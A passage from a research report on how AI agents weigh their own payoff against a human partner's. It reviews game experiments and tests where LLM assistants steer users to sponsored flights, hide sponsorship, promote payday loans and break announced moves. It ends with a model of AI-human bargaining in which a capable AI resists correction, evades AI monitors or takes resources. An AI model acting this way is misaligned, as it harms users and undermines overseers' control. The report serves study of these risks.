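The percentages show how often people preferred each agent to the other one they had tried. The self-centred agent scored the most points itself, but people scored worst when they played with it. Its teams scored highest when there were few targets, with Omit's close behind, and Omit's teams did about as well as its teams when there were many. Considering the person therefore lowered the team's score only slightly. Bottom-Feeder, which went out of its way to defer, was less successful. People liked it when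 targets were scarce, but when there were plenty it wasted time on low-value ones.

The gap between the human's score and the agent's score predicted which agent people chose, though the scores themselves did not reliably do so. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded being behind more than being ahead, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. A statistical model based on people's impressions predicted 81% to 84% of their choices, compared with 62% for one based on scores and other measurements of play.

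This supports the earlier finding that impressions matter more than points, even when people can see the points. It doesn't support the finding that people prefer less competent agents. However, Mayer and colleagues paid each participant the same $5 regardless of score. People might focus more on their own results if they could see them and had money at stake, a combination that neither study tested.

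The evidence on guilt is also mixed. Some players in the Coins study, all of them in the United States, wrote that they felt bad about taking points from the prosocial agents. Karpus and colleagues later measured little guilt among Americans who had exploited an AI. Their result is the better guide to what most people feel, because they asked everyone the same question, while the comments in the Coins study were a handful of examples.

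### Helping a teammate reach personal goals

Teammates can want different things. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied *Honor of Kings*, a game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. They asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. Winning was among the top five goals, but a high personal performance score got more votes. The players also wanted to join more of the fighting, collect more resources and have more highlight moments.

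The researchers started with an existing agent trained only to win, then added a reward for the four personal goals, with twice the weight of the reward for winning. If we treat the two rewards as being on a common scale, this is a blended objective with w = 1/3. In simulated matches, the resulting agent followed its human-like teammate around for the whole game, and its team won far less often. It had received credit whenever its teammate did well, including when it hadn't helped.

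To fix this, Gao and colleagues first estimated how well the teammate would do alongside the original agent. They then rewarded the new agent only for actions that improved on this baseline. They also had it spend half its training in teams of only agents, so that it kept its ability to win.

Each of the 30 people then played 20 matches, with four copies of either the original or the new agent as teammates.

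| Players and agent | Matches won | Performance score | Highlights per match | Share of fighting joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, original agent | 52% | 8.86 | 0.53 | 46% |
| Top 1%, new agent | 46.7% | 10.28 | 0.87 | 58% |
| Top 30%, original agent | 34% | 7.44 | 0.37 | 41% |
| Top 30%, new agent | 30% | 9.1 | 0.75 | 59% |

Players reported a better experience with the new agent even though they won less often. The win rates are consistent with 150 matches in each row, which would mean the two groups won 8 and 6 fewer matches with the new agent. Differences that small could be due to chance, but the win rate also fell slightly in 10,000 simulated matches.

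The experiment measures what an agent gives up to help someone, but it provides little evidence about exploitation. Winning was one of the players' own goals, so the agent had no separate goal that it could pursue by harming them. The training method would also need to change before it could protect anyone, because it leaves out actions that bring the person no gain, including those that get in their way. The added reward therefore encourages help but does not discourage harm. The researchers did not test the plain weighted-sum agent with people, because it rarely won in simulation.

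### Courteous cars

For self-driving cars, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed an objective that discourages harm without rewarding help. The car minimises

cost = own cost + λ · max(0, other driver's cost − benchmark cost)

where λ sets how courteous the car is. If the other driver is worse off than the benchmark, the car behaves like an agent with w = 1/(1 + λ). If they are at least as well off as the benchmark, it behaves selfishly. With a very high λ, this works much like the floors described in an earlier section.

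Sun and colleagues tried three benchmarks for how well the other driver would have done: if the car were not on the road, if it did everything it could to help them, and if it carried on as before. In many situations, all three lead to the same behaviour. In simulations, a courteous car left a larger gap when it changed lanes, or merged behind the other driver if that driver was going fast enough. It also waited for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left.

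The benchmarks lead to different behavior when a human driver wants to turn right into the path of the car. Under the first two, the car slows down and lets the human go first. Under the third, the car can keep going and still count as courteous, because the human would have had to wait anyway. A car can therefore lower the standard for courtesy by approaching fast enough. The Nash product has the same problem, since an agent gains by making its partner's alternative worse.

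The study used a simulated driver instead of live human drivers. The simulated driver always chose the best response to the car's plan, and the car had exact information about that driver's costs. Sun and colleagues also compared their formula with recordings of real traffic, and found that including courtesy brought the predicted paths significantly closer to the ones people had driven. Human drivers seem to give each other some consideration, but we can't tell from the recordings how they would treat a car that always did so.

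### Weighting, retaliation and exit compared

None of the experiments with people in this section includes everything a test for exploitation needs.

| Experiment | No-agent baseline | Agent that served only the person | Time with each agent | Ways to refuse or leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | 200 units | No | 10 rounds | Invest nothing |
| Hilbe and colleagues | None | No | 60 rounds | Defect, but not leave |
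| Chawla and colleagues | 0 points | No | One negotiation | Refuse the deal |
| *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* | Only for those who chose to play alone | No | One to three rounds before choosing | Play alone, in the third study |
| Mayer and colleagues | None | No | One round with few targets, one with many | State a preference afterwards |
| Gao and colleagues | None | No | Several matches | None |

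SAP's route experiment comes closest to the full design, although its drivers couldn't switch the adviser off.

The best evidence that an agent's objective can protect people comes from FAIR and the fairness-minded negotiators, because both had selfish counterparts trained in much the same way. But these agents pursued equality. Most of the evidence for simply blending the two payoffs comes from SARL's cleaning game. Giving weight to the person's payoff does not always protect them, since SAP's air-conditioning users ended up worse off than people with no adviser.

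Being able to refuse helped people most in the negotiations, where they could see exactly what they would get before they agreed. It was less useful to investors in the trust game. They could refuse by keeping their 20 units, but if they invested, they had to hand over the money before they knew how much would come back. MAX could therefore use a few generous repayments to make later investments look safe.

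Retaliation also lowers the person's own payoff, and it helps them only if the agent changes its behaviour in response, which the extortionate programs could not do. If the agent instead gives weight to the person's payoff, the person doesn't have to notice or give up anything, but they depend on whoever sets the weight.

The trust game's last round comes closest to showing how an agent acts when its partner's response can no longer lower the agent's payoff. MAX, which had repaid investors only to get more from them, returned nothing. FAIR's objective still included the investor's total, so it had the same reason to repay as in the first round.

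## Assistants that serve a company and a user

Researchers defined a payoff for each agent in the earlier sections, such as litres of fuel or units in a trust game. An assistant built on a large language model usually has no defined payoff, and it has no money, so it is less clear whose gain counts as the agent's own.

On a travel site it could be the site's gain, since the business that deploys the assistant earns the commission. It could also be the gain of the developer, which sells access to the model and may lose customers if the model gets a name for bad advice. Or it could be nobody's. Training may simply have left the model with a tendency to please people, or to promote whatever its instructions mention. These can conflict: a site profits when its assistant sells an overpriced flight, while the developer takes some of the blame. Below, u_A is the deploying company's payoff unless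 stated otherwise. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and deployer. (Worked examples are original arithmetic, except where a source is named.)

### How revenue gets into the advice

The most direct way to serve both the company and the user is to rank products by a combined score. A shop predicts what each product is worth to the customer, adds λ times the revenue it expects, and puts the highest total first. This is a blended objective with weight w = λ/(1 + λ) on revenue, so λ = 0.25 means w = 0.2.

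Suppose a $600 flight earns the site nothing and a $1,350 flight with a similar schedule earns it a commission. The user loses $750 by taking the more expensive flight, so the assistant recommends it only if w times the commission is more than (1 − w) times $750.

| Self-weight (w) | Commission at which the advice switches | As a share of the $1,350 fare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $750 | 56% |
| 0.7 | $321 | 24% |
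| 0.8 | $188 | 14% |
| 0.9 | $83 | 6% |
| 0.95 | $39 | 3% |

At ordinary commission rates, only a very selfish assistant would give this advice. Small weights matter more when the products are nearly equal. If the better of two pairs of headphones is worth just $2 more to the customer, an assistant with w = 0.2 recommends the worse pair whenever its commission is over $8 higher. Each customer loses little, but the losses add up across a large shop's customers.

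Advertising can bring in revenue without a ranking score. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) designs a way to place ads in a chatbot's replies that roughly maximises "social welfare", defined as the advertisers' utility plus the platform's. The user's utility isn't included, and the user matters only because an ad should fit what they seem to want. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025) proposes selling the follow-up questions that a chatbot suggests. Someone asking about running shoes might see a paid suggestion to learn more about trail running shoes. Advertisers could therefore influence what people ask next even if every answer were impartial.

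Engagement targets work similarly. If a company earns money for each minute of conversation, an assistant that gives weight to the company's revenue has a reason to stretch a two-minute answer to ten minutes.

A business can also write an instruction in the system prompt, which a chatbot reads before the user's message and which the user normally doesn't see. An instruction to favour certain airlines contains no number, so the weight w depends on how the model's training leads it to interpret the words, and the business may not know what that weight is.

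### Tests with a sponsor and a user

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged each model to favour sponsoring airlines but didn't require it to. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

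Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In another test, the user asked to book the cheaper flight, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored one anyway. If it did, they also noted whether it described that flight more favourably and whether it failed to disclose the sponsorship. The last three columns of the table below show averages of the rates that Wu and colleagues report for different users and reasoning settings.

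| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Raised it unasked | Then praised it more | Then hid the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 96% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 2% | 98% |

No model was best on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight least often and rarely praised it more than the cheaper one, but it almost never disclosed that the flight was sponsored. Grok 4.1 Fast steered people toward the sponsored flight the most, but also disclosed the sponsorship the most. A regulator who checked only for disclosure would therefore wrongly rank Grok above Claude.

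The figures need some caution. The paper's text gives the rate at which Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning brought up the sponsored flight as 28% to 50%, but its table gives 56% to 69%. Developers have also since released newer models.

The second test has an unusually clear no-agent baseline because the user had already chosen the cheaper flight. A user whom the assistant talked out of that choice would end up below both this baseline and the best-for-partner benchmark. But no real customers took part, so the test shows how often models tried to steer people, not how often they would succeed.

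Models can steer users without saying anything false. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared how models described sponsored books and other books. When a model had sponsored books to place but was not told to persuade, it described both kinds alike. When it was told to persuade, it used superlatives and emotional language more often for sponsored books, by 96 percentage points, and wrote 67 more words about them. It also attached caveats to the other books more often, by 55 points. Fabrication rose by only 3 points, so a rule against false claims would not cover most of the steering.

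The most serious test involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. The user described money troubles, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Wu and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in 0% to 1% of trials, while the other nine models did so in at least 60%. The instruction therefore didn't make the suggestion inevitable.

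### A second team's results

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. They promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of their trials.

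That count came from a search for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also include replies that warned against them. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated that the error rate was below 2%, but a sample of 30 could contain no mistakes even if the true rate were nearly 10%. The promotion rate would still be very high with that much error.

The flight advice was harder to measure because the results depended on which language model classified the replies. For the same replies, the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71% with different classifiers. The classifications differed most on whether a reply hid information, so the last column of the table above is the least reliable. One model labeled 5% of replies to the booking request as hiding sponsorship, and another labeled 33%.

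Maier and colleagues also tested what users could do to avoid sponsored recommendations. Adding one sentence to the user's message, asking for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI ones. The table may not account for most of the drop, since telling the models to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, lowered the open-weight rate to 2.4%. Telling them to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors lowered it to 3.7%.

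The models mostly obeyed users who knew what to ask for, but those users also need the least protection from a selfish agent. Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to ask is the strongest remedy they measured, and they expect price-comparison services to limit the harm further. They accept that neither remedy would do much for someone in financial distress who follows the first suggestion.

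Instructions from the company's side were less dependable. When the system prompt told GPT-4o to act only for the customer, its rate fell from 45% to 26%. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, many models shifted in the direction they were instructed to, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under almost all of the instructions, including the one to serve only the user. A business that writes "put the customer first" in its system prompt still has to test whether the model does so.

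### Do these models have a self-weight?

Wu and colleagues tried to estimate how much each model cares about the two sides. They told the model the user's wealth and the site's commission rate, and fitted its choices to

agent's payoff = β · user's payoff + γ · company's payoff

plus a baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight whatever the stakes. If β and γ are both positive, dividing by their sum gives a blended objective with w = γ/(β + γ). For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, β = 0.81 and γ = 0.35, so w is about 0.30. For Gemini 3 Pro it is about 0.004. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning has negative values for both, which no w between 0 and 1 can represent.

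These weights aren't comparable with those in the flight example. The formula divides the price by the user's wealth, so an extra $750 counts 400 times as much for someone with $500 as for someone with $200,000. The company's commission isn't adjusted this way, so the assistant effectively gives it more weight relative to the price when the user is richer.

The models treated richer users worse on average. When Wu and colleagues hinted at a user's wealth through occupation and circumstances, models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of privileged users and 49% of disadvantaged ones. Reasoning widened the gap. Nobody asked the richer users whether they wanted to pay more, although one could defend the difference on the grounds that $750 matters less to them.

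In 1,200 trials by Maier and colleagues, how often GPT-3.5 Turbo made sponsored recommendations depended much more on the user's wealth than on the commission. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points.

At a 1% commission, the company gains $13.50 from the more expensive flight in the example above, so an agent with a blended objective would recommend it only if w were above 0.98. But GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight to users with $5,000 in 71% of trials at that commission. It seems to follow the hint to favour sponsors unless the fare looks unaffordable, without weighing what the company gains. Capping commissions would protect users of an agent with a blended objective, but it would do little for GPT-3.5 Turbo's users.

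Maier and colleagues also present their estimate of the baseline tendency, 0.81, as a close match for the original 0.86. But their estimate is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of 69%, while the original estimates all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities, so the match may be a coincidence. The weak effect of commission doesn't depend on this comparison.

Even a clearly positive β wouldn't show that a model values the user's payoff for its own sake. Wu and colleagues note that a company's long-run profit depends on keeping users happy, so the company's payoff may include part of the user's. Some of the model's apparent concern for the user would then be a means to the company's profit.

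### Social preferences in games

Trust games can also test for a stable disposition. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play both roles in the kind of trust game that Dezfouli and colleagues used. When given no character to play, all three models sent and returned points, which a purely selfish player wouldn't do in a single round.

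Telling a model to play as a selfish or an unselfish person changed its choices more than changing the model or the version of the game did. When playing as a selfish person, all three models were less trusting and less generous than people. In repeated games, their reactions to earlier moves looked nearly random. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the human comparison group was 82 women from an earlier experiment, so the exact rankings are of little use now. But one word in the prompt can reverse a model's preference, so that preference gives a user little protection from whoever writes the prompt.

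Telling a model to maximise its own profit can also reduce that profit. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had models send money for ten rounds to a program that received triple the amount sent and returned a fixed share of it. When the program returned everything, a sender could end with $300. OpenAI's o3-mini ended with about $120 when told to maximise profit and about $288 when told to be helpful. OpenAI's o1-mini earned even less when told to maximise profit, and in its written reasoning it treated the game as a single round in which the receiver would keep everything. DeepSeek-R1 tried small amounts first and ended with about $225 when told to maximise profit.

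This resembles SARL's advantage over selfish agents but has a different cause. The program returned all the money, so it gained nothing from o3-mini's larger transfers. The helpful prompt made the model more trusting, which happened to earn the model more money.

Newer models vary just as much from game to game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play games in groups of five for ten rounds. Each model made a private plan, announced a move and then chose one. In groups of identical models, GPT-5.2 departed from its announced move 97% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15% of the time in one where the group's reward depended on the member who put in the least effort. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 62% across six games, and Llama's from 10% to 99%.

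Some broken promises hurt no one. In the restaurant game, Llama agents said they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left everybody better off. GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals and earned a third less. This is another reason to measure partners' payoffs directly instead of counting lies. In groups that mixed different models, some models earned more than others from the start, and the gaps lasted all ten rounds. No people took part, but a person who takes announcements at face value could presumably lose out in the same way.

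### Training a weight into the model

Developers could try to train the disposition into a model instead of relying on prompts. In 2024, Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues took a small version of Google's Gemma 2 and trained it further on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They rewarded one version for the two players' combined points, which amounts to w = 0.5, and penalized another for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Both kinds of training made the model more cooperative, and some of the change carried over to other simple games.

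In those games, the reward can include the partner's payoff because the rules state it. A travel assistant would have to estimate what the flight is worth to the user, which raises all the measurement problems described earlier. A conversation about money troubles is also far more complicated than a table of four outcomes.

An assistant could instead imitate considerate people, but Çelikok and colleagues argue that this may fail over a long relationship. In their thought experiment, an office assistant trained on ordinary workplace conversations allocates tasks unfairly, so employees stop telling it about their personal constraints. Such silence was rare in its training data, so it never learned to ask about them. Small departures from good behaviour can change how people act and leave the assistant with less information about what they need.

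### What the developers have promised

OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour are called the Model Spec. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a section titled "No other objectives" commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. In this report's terms, OpenAI's revenue gets a weight of 0. The company also promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover a travel site that runs an OpenAI model under the site's own system prompt, which is the situation Wu and colleagues tested.

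In January 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would carry ads. Maier and colleagues cite reports that the ads were bringing in about $100 million a year within six weeks. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that ads don't influence answers, and OpenAI promises to label the ads clearly. Users can avoid them by paying for a higher tier or by accepting fewer free messages. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the company wouldn't accept money to influence an answer. This design keeps w at 0 in the answer, and OpenAI earns its money from the ads beside it.

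Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Businesses that deploy Claude, which the constitution calls operators, can restrict and adjust what Claude does for users, for instance by having it discuss only their own products. But operators may not turn Claude against the basic interests of the users it is talking to, such as by having it deceive them in ways that harm them. This works like a minimum for the user's payoff, above which operators can pursue their commercial interests. The constitution also says that Claude should not value Anthropic's own commercial success intrinsically.

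How much the floor protects users depends on what counts as a basic interest. A payday loan seems clearly to harm one. It is harder to say whether a flight that costs $750 too much does, and headphones worth $2 less probably don't.

### Loyalty or disclosure

Some writers think an assistant should give no weight to its company's gain. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) starts from the legal duty of loyalty that human agents, such as brokers, owe the people they act for. In its example, a user sets a maximum price and an AI agent buys from a more expensive seller that has an arrangement with the agent's company. The user still pays less than the maximum but doesn't get the best deal available, and the paper treats this as a breach of loyalty. In effect, it applies the best-for-partner benchmark, which an assistant could fail even if most people would consider it helpful.

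*AI loyalty* (2020) adds that a built-in conflict of interest does limited harm while a system is weak and narrow, but does more harm as people rely on the system for important decisions. It says loyalty could also benefit companies, because people could safely give a loyal assistant private information that they should keep from a disloyal one.

The argument for allowing some commercial influence is that it can make assistants more widely available. OpenAI says that ads help fund its free and low-cost tiers, and a person who can't afford a subscription may be better off with a slightly biased assistant than with none. A business that is not allowed to mention its own products might not offer an assistant. If some commercial interest is unavoidable, people should at least know about it. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, the Open Markets Institute argues that policymakers should ensure either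 that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent works for a corporation.

Disclosure has an advantage over a written promise because outsiders can check for it. It may already be a legal duty in the United States, where regulators have treated undisclosed paid rankings as deceptive, according to Wu and colleagues. But disclosure doesn't change the advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Companies can also easily weaken a label over time. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* notes that Google's ads lost their coloured background over the years, and argues that a grey background and the word "Sponsored" barely set ChatGPT's ads apart.

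Loyalty looks like the better rule for advice that people can't easily check, such as advice about loans. Ads are a reasonable compromise for free products as long as they stay outside the answer. Reece (2026), in *Ads are coming to ChatGPT*, doubts they will stay there. He quotes OpenAI's pledge not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and replies that a company earning money from ads finds it hard not to optimise for more of them.

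OpenAI says it doesn't ask ChatGPT to favour sponsors, but outside evidence can't yet settle whether it is keeping its word. The sponsorship tests show only what models do when a business asks them to favour a sponsor. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes early results on how well OpenAI's models followed its rules, with room for improvement, but OpenAI ran those tests itself.

Researchers could check part of the pledge by sending the same questions from accounts with ads and accounts without them. If the accounts with ads got answers that mentioned advertisers' products more often, the separation would have failed. This test wouldn't catch a bias trained into the model that serves both kinds of account. To detect that, researchers would need to record answers about a company before and after it started advertising, and compare them with answers about similar companies that never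 did.

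## When the agent is far more capable than its partner

A travel site needs customers, so even an assistant that serves only the site has some reason to treat them well. SAP needed drivers to keep taking its advice, MAX needed investors to hand over more money, and SARL needed protection from its own bad predictions. These reasons for instrumental weighting all depend on something the agent lacks, so they disappear for an agent that can do the human's part itself, predicts people almost perfectly and can't be harmed by their retaliation.

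SARL's formula, w = 1 − ρ/μ, gives a rough idea of which change matters most. In the earlier example, the correlation was 0.4 and the accuracy was 0.8, so w was 0.5. Perfect prediction would raise w only to 0.6. But if the agent's score no longer depends on how the human does, the correlation falls to 0 and w rises to 1, whatever the accuracy. Worked examples in this section are original arithmetic, except where a source is named.

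### A model of people and AI dividing resources

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what would protect people once AI no longer needs them. Mutualism is the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners. In the model, humanity and the population of AI systems divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and their payoff is

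u_H = 1 − exp(−s · x)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, which gave them a payoff of about 0.63. This is the no-agent baseline, b_H. AI raises s, so people need fewer resources to live as well as before. With s = 10 they need a tenth of the total. Mohseni calls this required share x_h.

The AI has its own goal, and its output towards that goal is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. This holds only if humans get enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI relies on. If they get less, output drops to a fraction θ of that amount. At θ = 0 the AI can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them at all. The AI's payoff is a blended objective:

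U = w · (goal output) + (1 − w) · u_H

Mohseni writes α for the partner weight, 1 − w.

The two sides settle on a division through Nash's bargaining solution, where the exponent p represents the AI's bargaining power. If they fail to agree, humans lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff, and the AI loses γκ of its output. Humans can suffer this loss without a war, for example if the AI outbids them for land and energy.

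### When trade is enough

Suppose the AI is selfish, with w = 1. Alone, it produces θκ. With human help it produces κ(1 − x), which is more only if x is below 1 − θ. Both sides can therefore do better than their baselines only if

θ < 1 − x_h

The share that keeps humans working must also be below 1 − θ, where θ is the AI's output without humans as a fraction of its output with them. If people need a tenth of the resources, trade can keep them above the baseline until the AI could produce 90% as much without them. Capability cancels out of the comparison, so the trade ends when the AI becomes independent enough of humans. Mohseni assumes that this independence grows with capability, but concedes that it might not if new tasks for humans keep appearing.

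The condition shows only that a good deal exists, and an AI with enough bargaining power can insist on a worse one. Suppose people will keep working for a share of 0.05, and would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining broke down. An AI with all the bargaining power gives them that share, which is worth 0.39 to them. This is less than the 0.63 they had before AI, but they accept it because refusing would leave them with 0.32. This can happen even when the AI can produce nothing without them.

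Some economists hope that comparative advantage will protect people, because even if AI is better at everything, both sides gain when people do the work at which they are least far behind. Mohseni replies that people must contribute more than the resources they need, and comparative advantage guarantees only that they contribute something. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) makes the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, using the example of horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived but whose work wasn't always worth the hay they ate.

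Competition among AIs for human partners would raise the human share, though never above 1 − θ. Competition among people lowers that share, because if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of people control the computing that the AI depends on. With κ = 100, this elite stays above its baseline until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI is selfish. When θ is 0.5, everyone else needs the AI to have a partner weight of 0.81 to stay above their own baseline. The two groups differ because the calculation assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and loses more in a conflict.

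People could also rely on threats. A selfish AI that is fully independent will leave people above their baseline only if γ is larger than x_h. But γ measures the threat as a fraction of the AI's output, so a threat of fixed size gives a smaller γ as the AI improves. If people could destroy 20 units of output, γ would be 0.2 at κ = 100, enough to secure the tenth they need, but only 0.02 at κ = 1,000, which is too little.

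People who foresee all this might stop AI development while they still can. In a two-period version of the model, they keep today's deal if they halt, and otherwise bargain again with a stronger AI. In one example, Mohseni counts the cases where people halt even though some later division would have been better for both sides. These are 65% of cases with a selfish AI, 86% with a partner weight of 0.8, and none at 0.998 or above. Moderate generosity makes halting more common because it gives people a better deal now, which they would lose later. A binding promise from the AI would solve the problem, but the AI may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it.

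### How much weight must replace trade

When θ = 1, giving people the share x_h costs the AI κ · x_h of its own output and raises their payoff from 0 to b_H. The blended objective favours this only if (1 − w) · b_H is larger than w · κ · x_h. The partner weight must therefore be at least

κ · x_h / (κ · x_h + b_H)

With s = 10, the bound is 0.61, 0.94 and 0.99 for κ of 10, 100 and 1,000. It holds under any bargaining rule. The table also gives the exact requirement when the AI has all the bargaining power and the bound when human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability.

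| Capability (κ) | Lower bound on partner weight, s = 10 | Requirement if the AI has all the bargaining power, s = 10 | Lower bound if s = κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.731 | 0.613 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.613 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.613 |

An AI that puts 90% of the weight on the human's payoff can still leave people with nothing if it is free to choose. At κ = 100 and w = 0.1, all the resources together add 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the blended objective when the AI holds them. In human hands, even the first small share adds at a rate of only 0.9 × 10 = 9.

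All these numbers depend on the units of the two payoffs. A rise in κ has the same effect as restating the agent's payoff in cents while leaving the human's in dollars. A designer could cancel this effect by dividing the agent's output by κ after every improvement, which would hold the lower bound at 0.14, but the agent would then give its goal less weight each time it got better at pursuing it.

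Mohseni claims more generally that, in any fixed units, the required partner weight approaches 1 as capability grows. This assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to people at their baseline. The required weight stays bounded away from 1 if the AI's goals can be satisfied, or if human productivity keeps pace, as the last column shows. Mohseni doubts that human productivity can keep pace, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can shrink those needs only so far.

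The required weight depends heavily on whether the value of the AI's goal grows with capability. Mohseni solved the model at 16,384 combinations of settings and looked separately at those where the AI had high independence and bargaining power and people would lose a lot from conflict. In those cases, the median required weight was 0.984 if the goal's value grew with capability and 0.511 if it didn't. These medians depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the settings, so they aren't forecasts.

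One response is to give AIs what they want when doing so takes few resources, as *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes. The paper warns that this approach doesn't scale indefinitely, because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

An AI can fall short of the bound without making people worse off. If it can reach its highest payoff without taking anything people have, δ is 0, and people keep their baseline by living apart from it. Meeting the bound also doesn't guarantee people much of the gain. With s = 10, an AI can keep nine tenths of all resources and still leave people as well off as before.

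People may also want the power to correct the AI, which an AI with its own goal has a reason to resist. Mohseni considers an AI with all the bargaining power and a goal whose value is capped. People put a weight c on control and would use it to correct the AI with probability ρ. For the AI to accept this oversight, its partner weight must be at least ρg/(ρg + c), where g is the value it places on its goal. With c = 0.5 and g = 1, the minimum is 0.29 if correction is 20% likely and 0.64 if it is 90% likely. An AI therefore has to care more about people to accept effective oversight than to accept weak oversight. The robot in an assistance game, which has w = 0, would meet all of these requirements if it understood the human's payoff correctly.

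### Care for the wrong thing

Training may instead teach an AI to care about something that is easier to measure. In Mohseni's version, the AI cares about a proxy made up of ψ times the human payoff plus a constant, where ψ is the proxy's fidelity. It then bargains as if its partner weight were

(1 − w)ψ / (w + (1 − w)ψ)

This is the rescaling formula from the section on measuring payoffs, with ψ as the change of units. An AI with a partner weight of 0.99 acts as if its weight were 0.98 when ψ is 0.5, and 0.91 when ψ is 0.1. A weight of 0.91 is below the 0.94 needed at κ = 100.

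The formula probably understates the danger, because it treats the rest of the proxy as something the AI can't change. A proxy such as customer ratings, which the shopping assistant kept high with false claims, can reward an AI for harming people, and that is worse than diluting its concern for them.

### Selection against generous AIs

Even an AI that gives the right weight to a human partner's payoff has to survive in competition with other AIs. Mohseni supposes that variants of AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Generous variants leave people a share x_a and selfish ones leave nothing, but monitors catch a selfish variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Selfish variants spread whenever their expected loss to monitoring, σq, is less than x_a.

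The more that generous variants leave people, the larger the share of selfish variants monitors must catch. If a caught variant loses half its resources, monitors must catch at least one selfish variant in five when generous variants leave people 10%, and at least three in five when they leave 30%.

Policing can also collapse if the monitors are AIs from the same population. Suppose they catch 90% of selfish variants when nearly all the AIs are generous. With the same penalty, selfish variants take over once they exceed 78% of the population if the gift is 10%, or 33% if the gift is 30%. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

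One generous AI can't make up for the rest either. When several AIs care about people, each would prefer that another one gave up the resources to help them. In Mohseni's model, a single AI with resources and too low a partner weight is enough to eventually bring the human share down to x_h or below, because it keeps growing while the generous AIs give their resources away.

The weak point is the assumption that variants spread in proportion to the payoff they keep. Companies now decide which models to copy, and they have reasons to drop one that mistreats customers. Mohseni also counts being dropped as a sanction. Whether that sanction is large enough depends on whether customers notice the mistreatment, and the tests of sponsored recommendations suggest they often couldn't.

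### Whether a tiny weight would be enough

A partner weight of 0.99 seems to contradict a well-known argument that almost any concern for people would save them. The argument came up in reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares claims that a superintelligence with no concern for people would kill them to free the energy in the biosphere and the Sun for other uses, and to stop them from building a rival.

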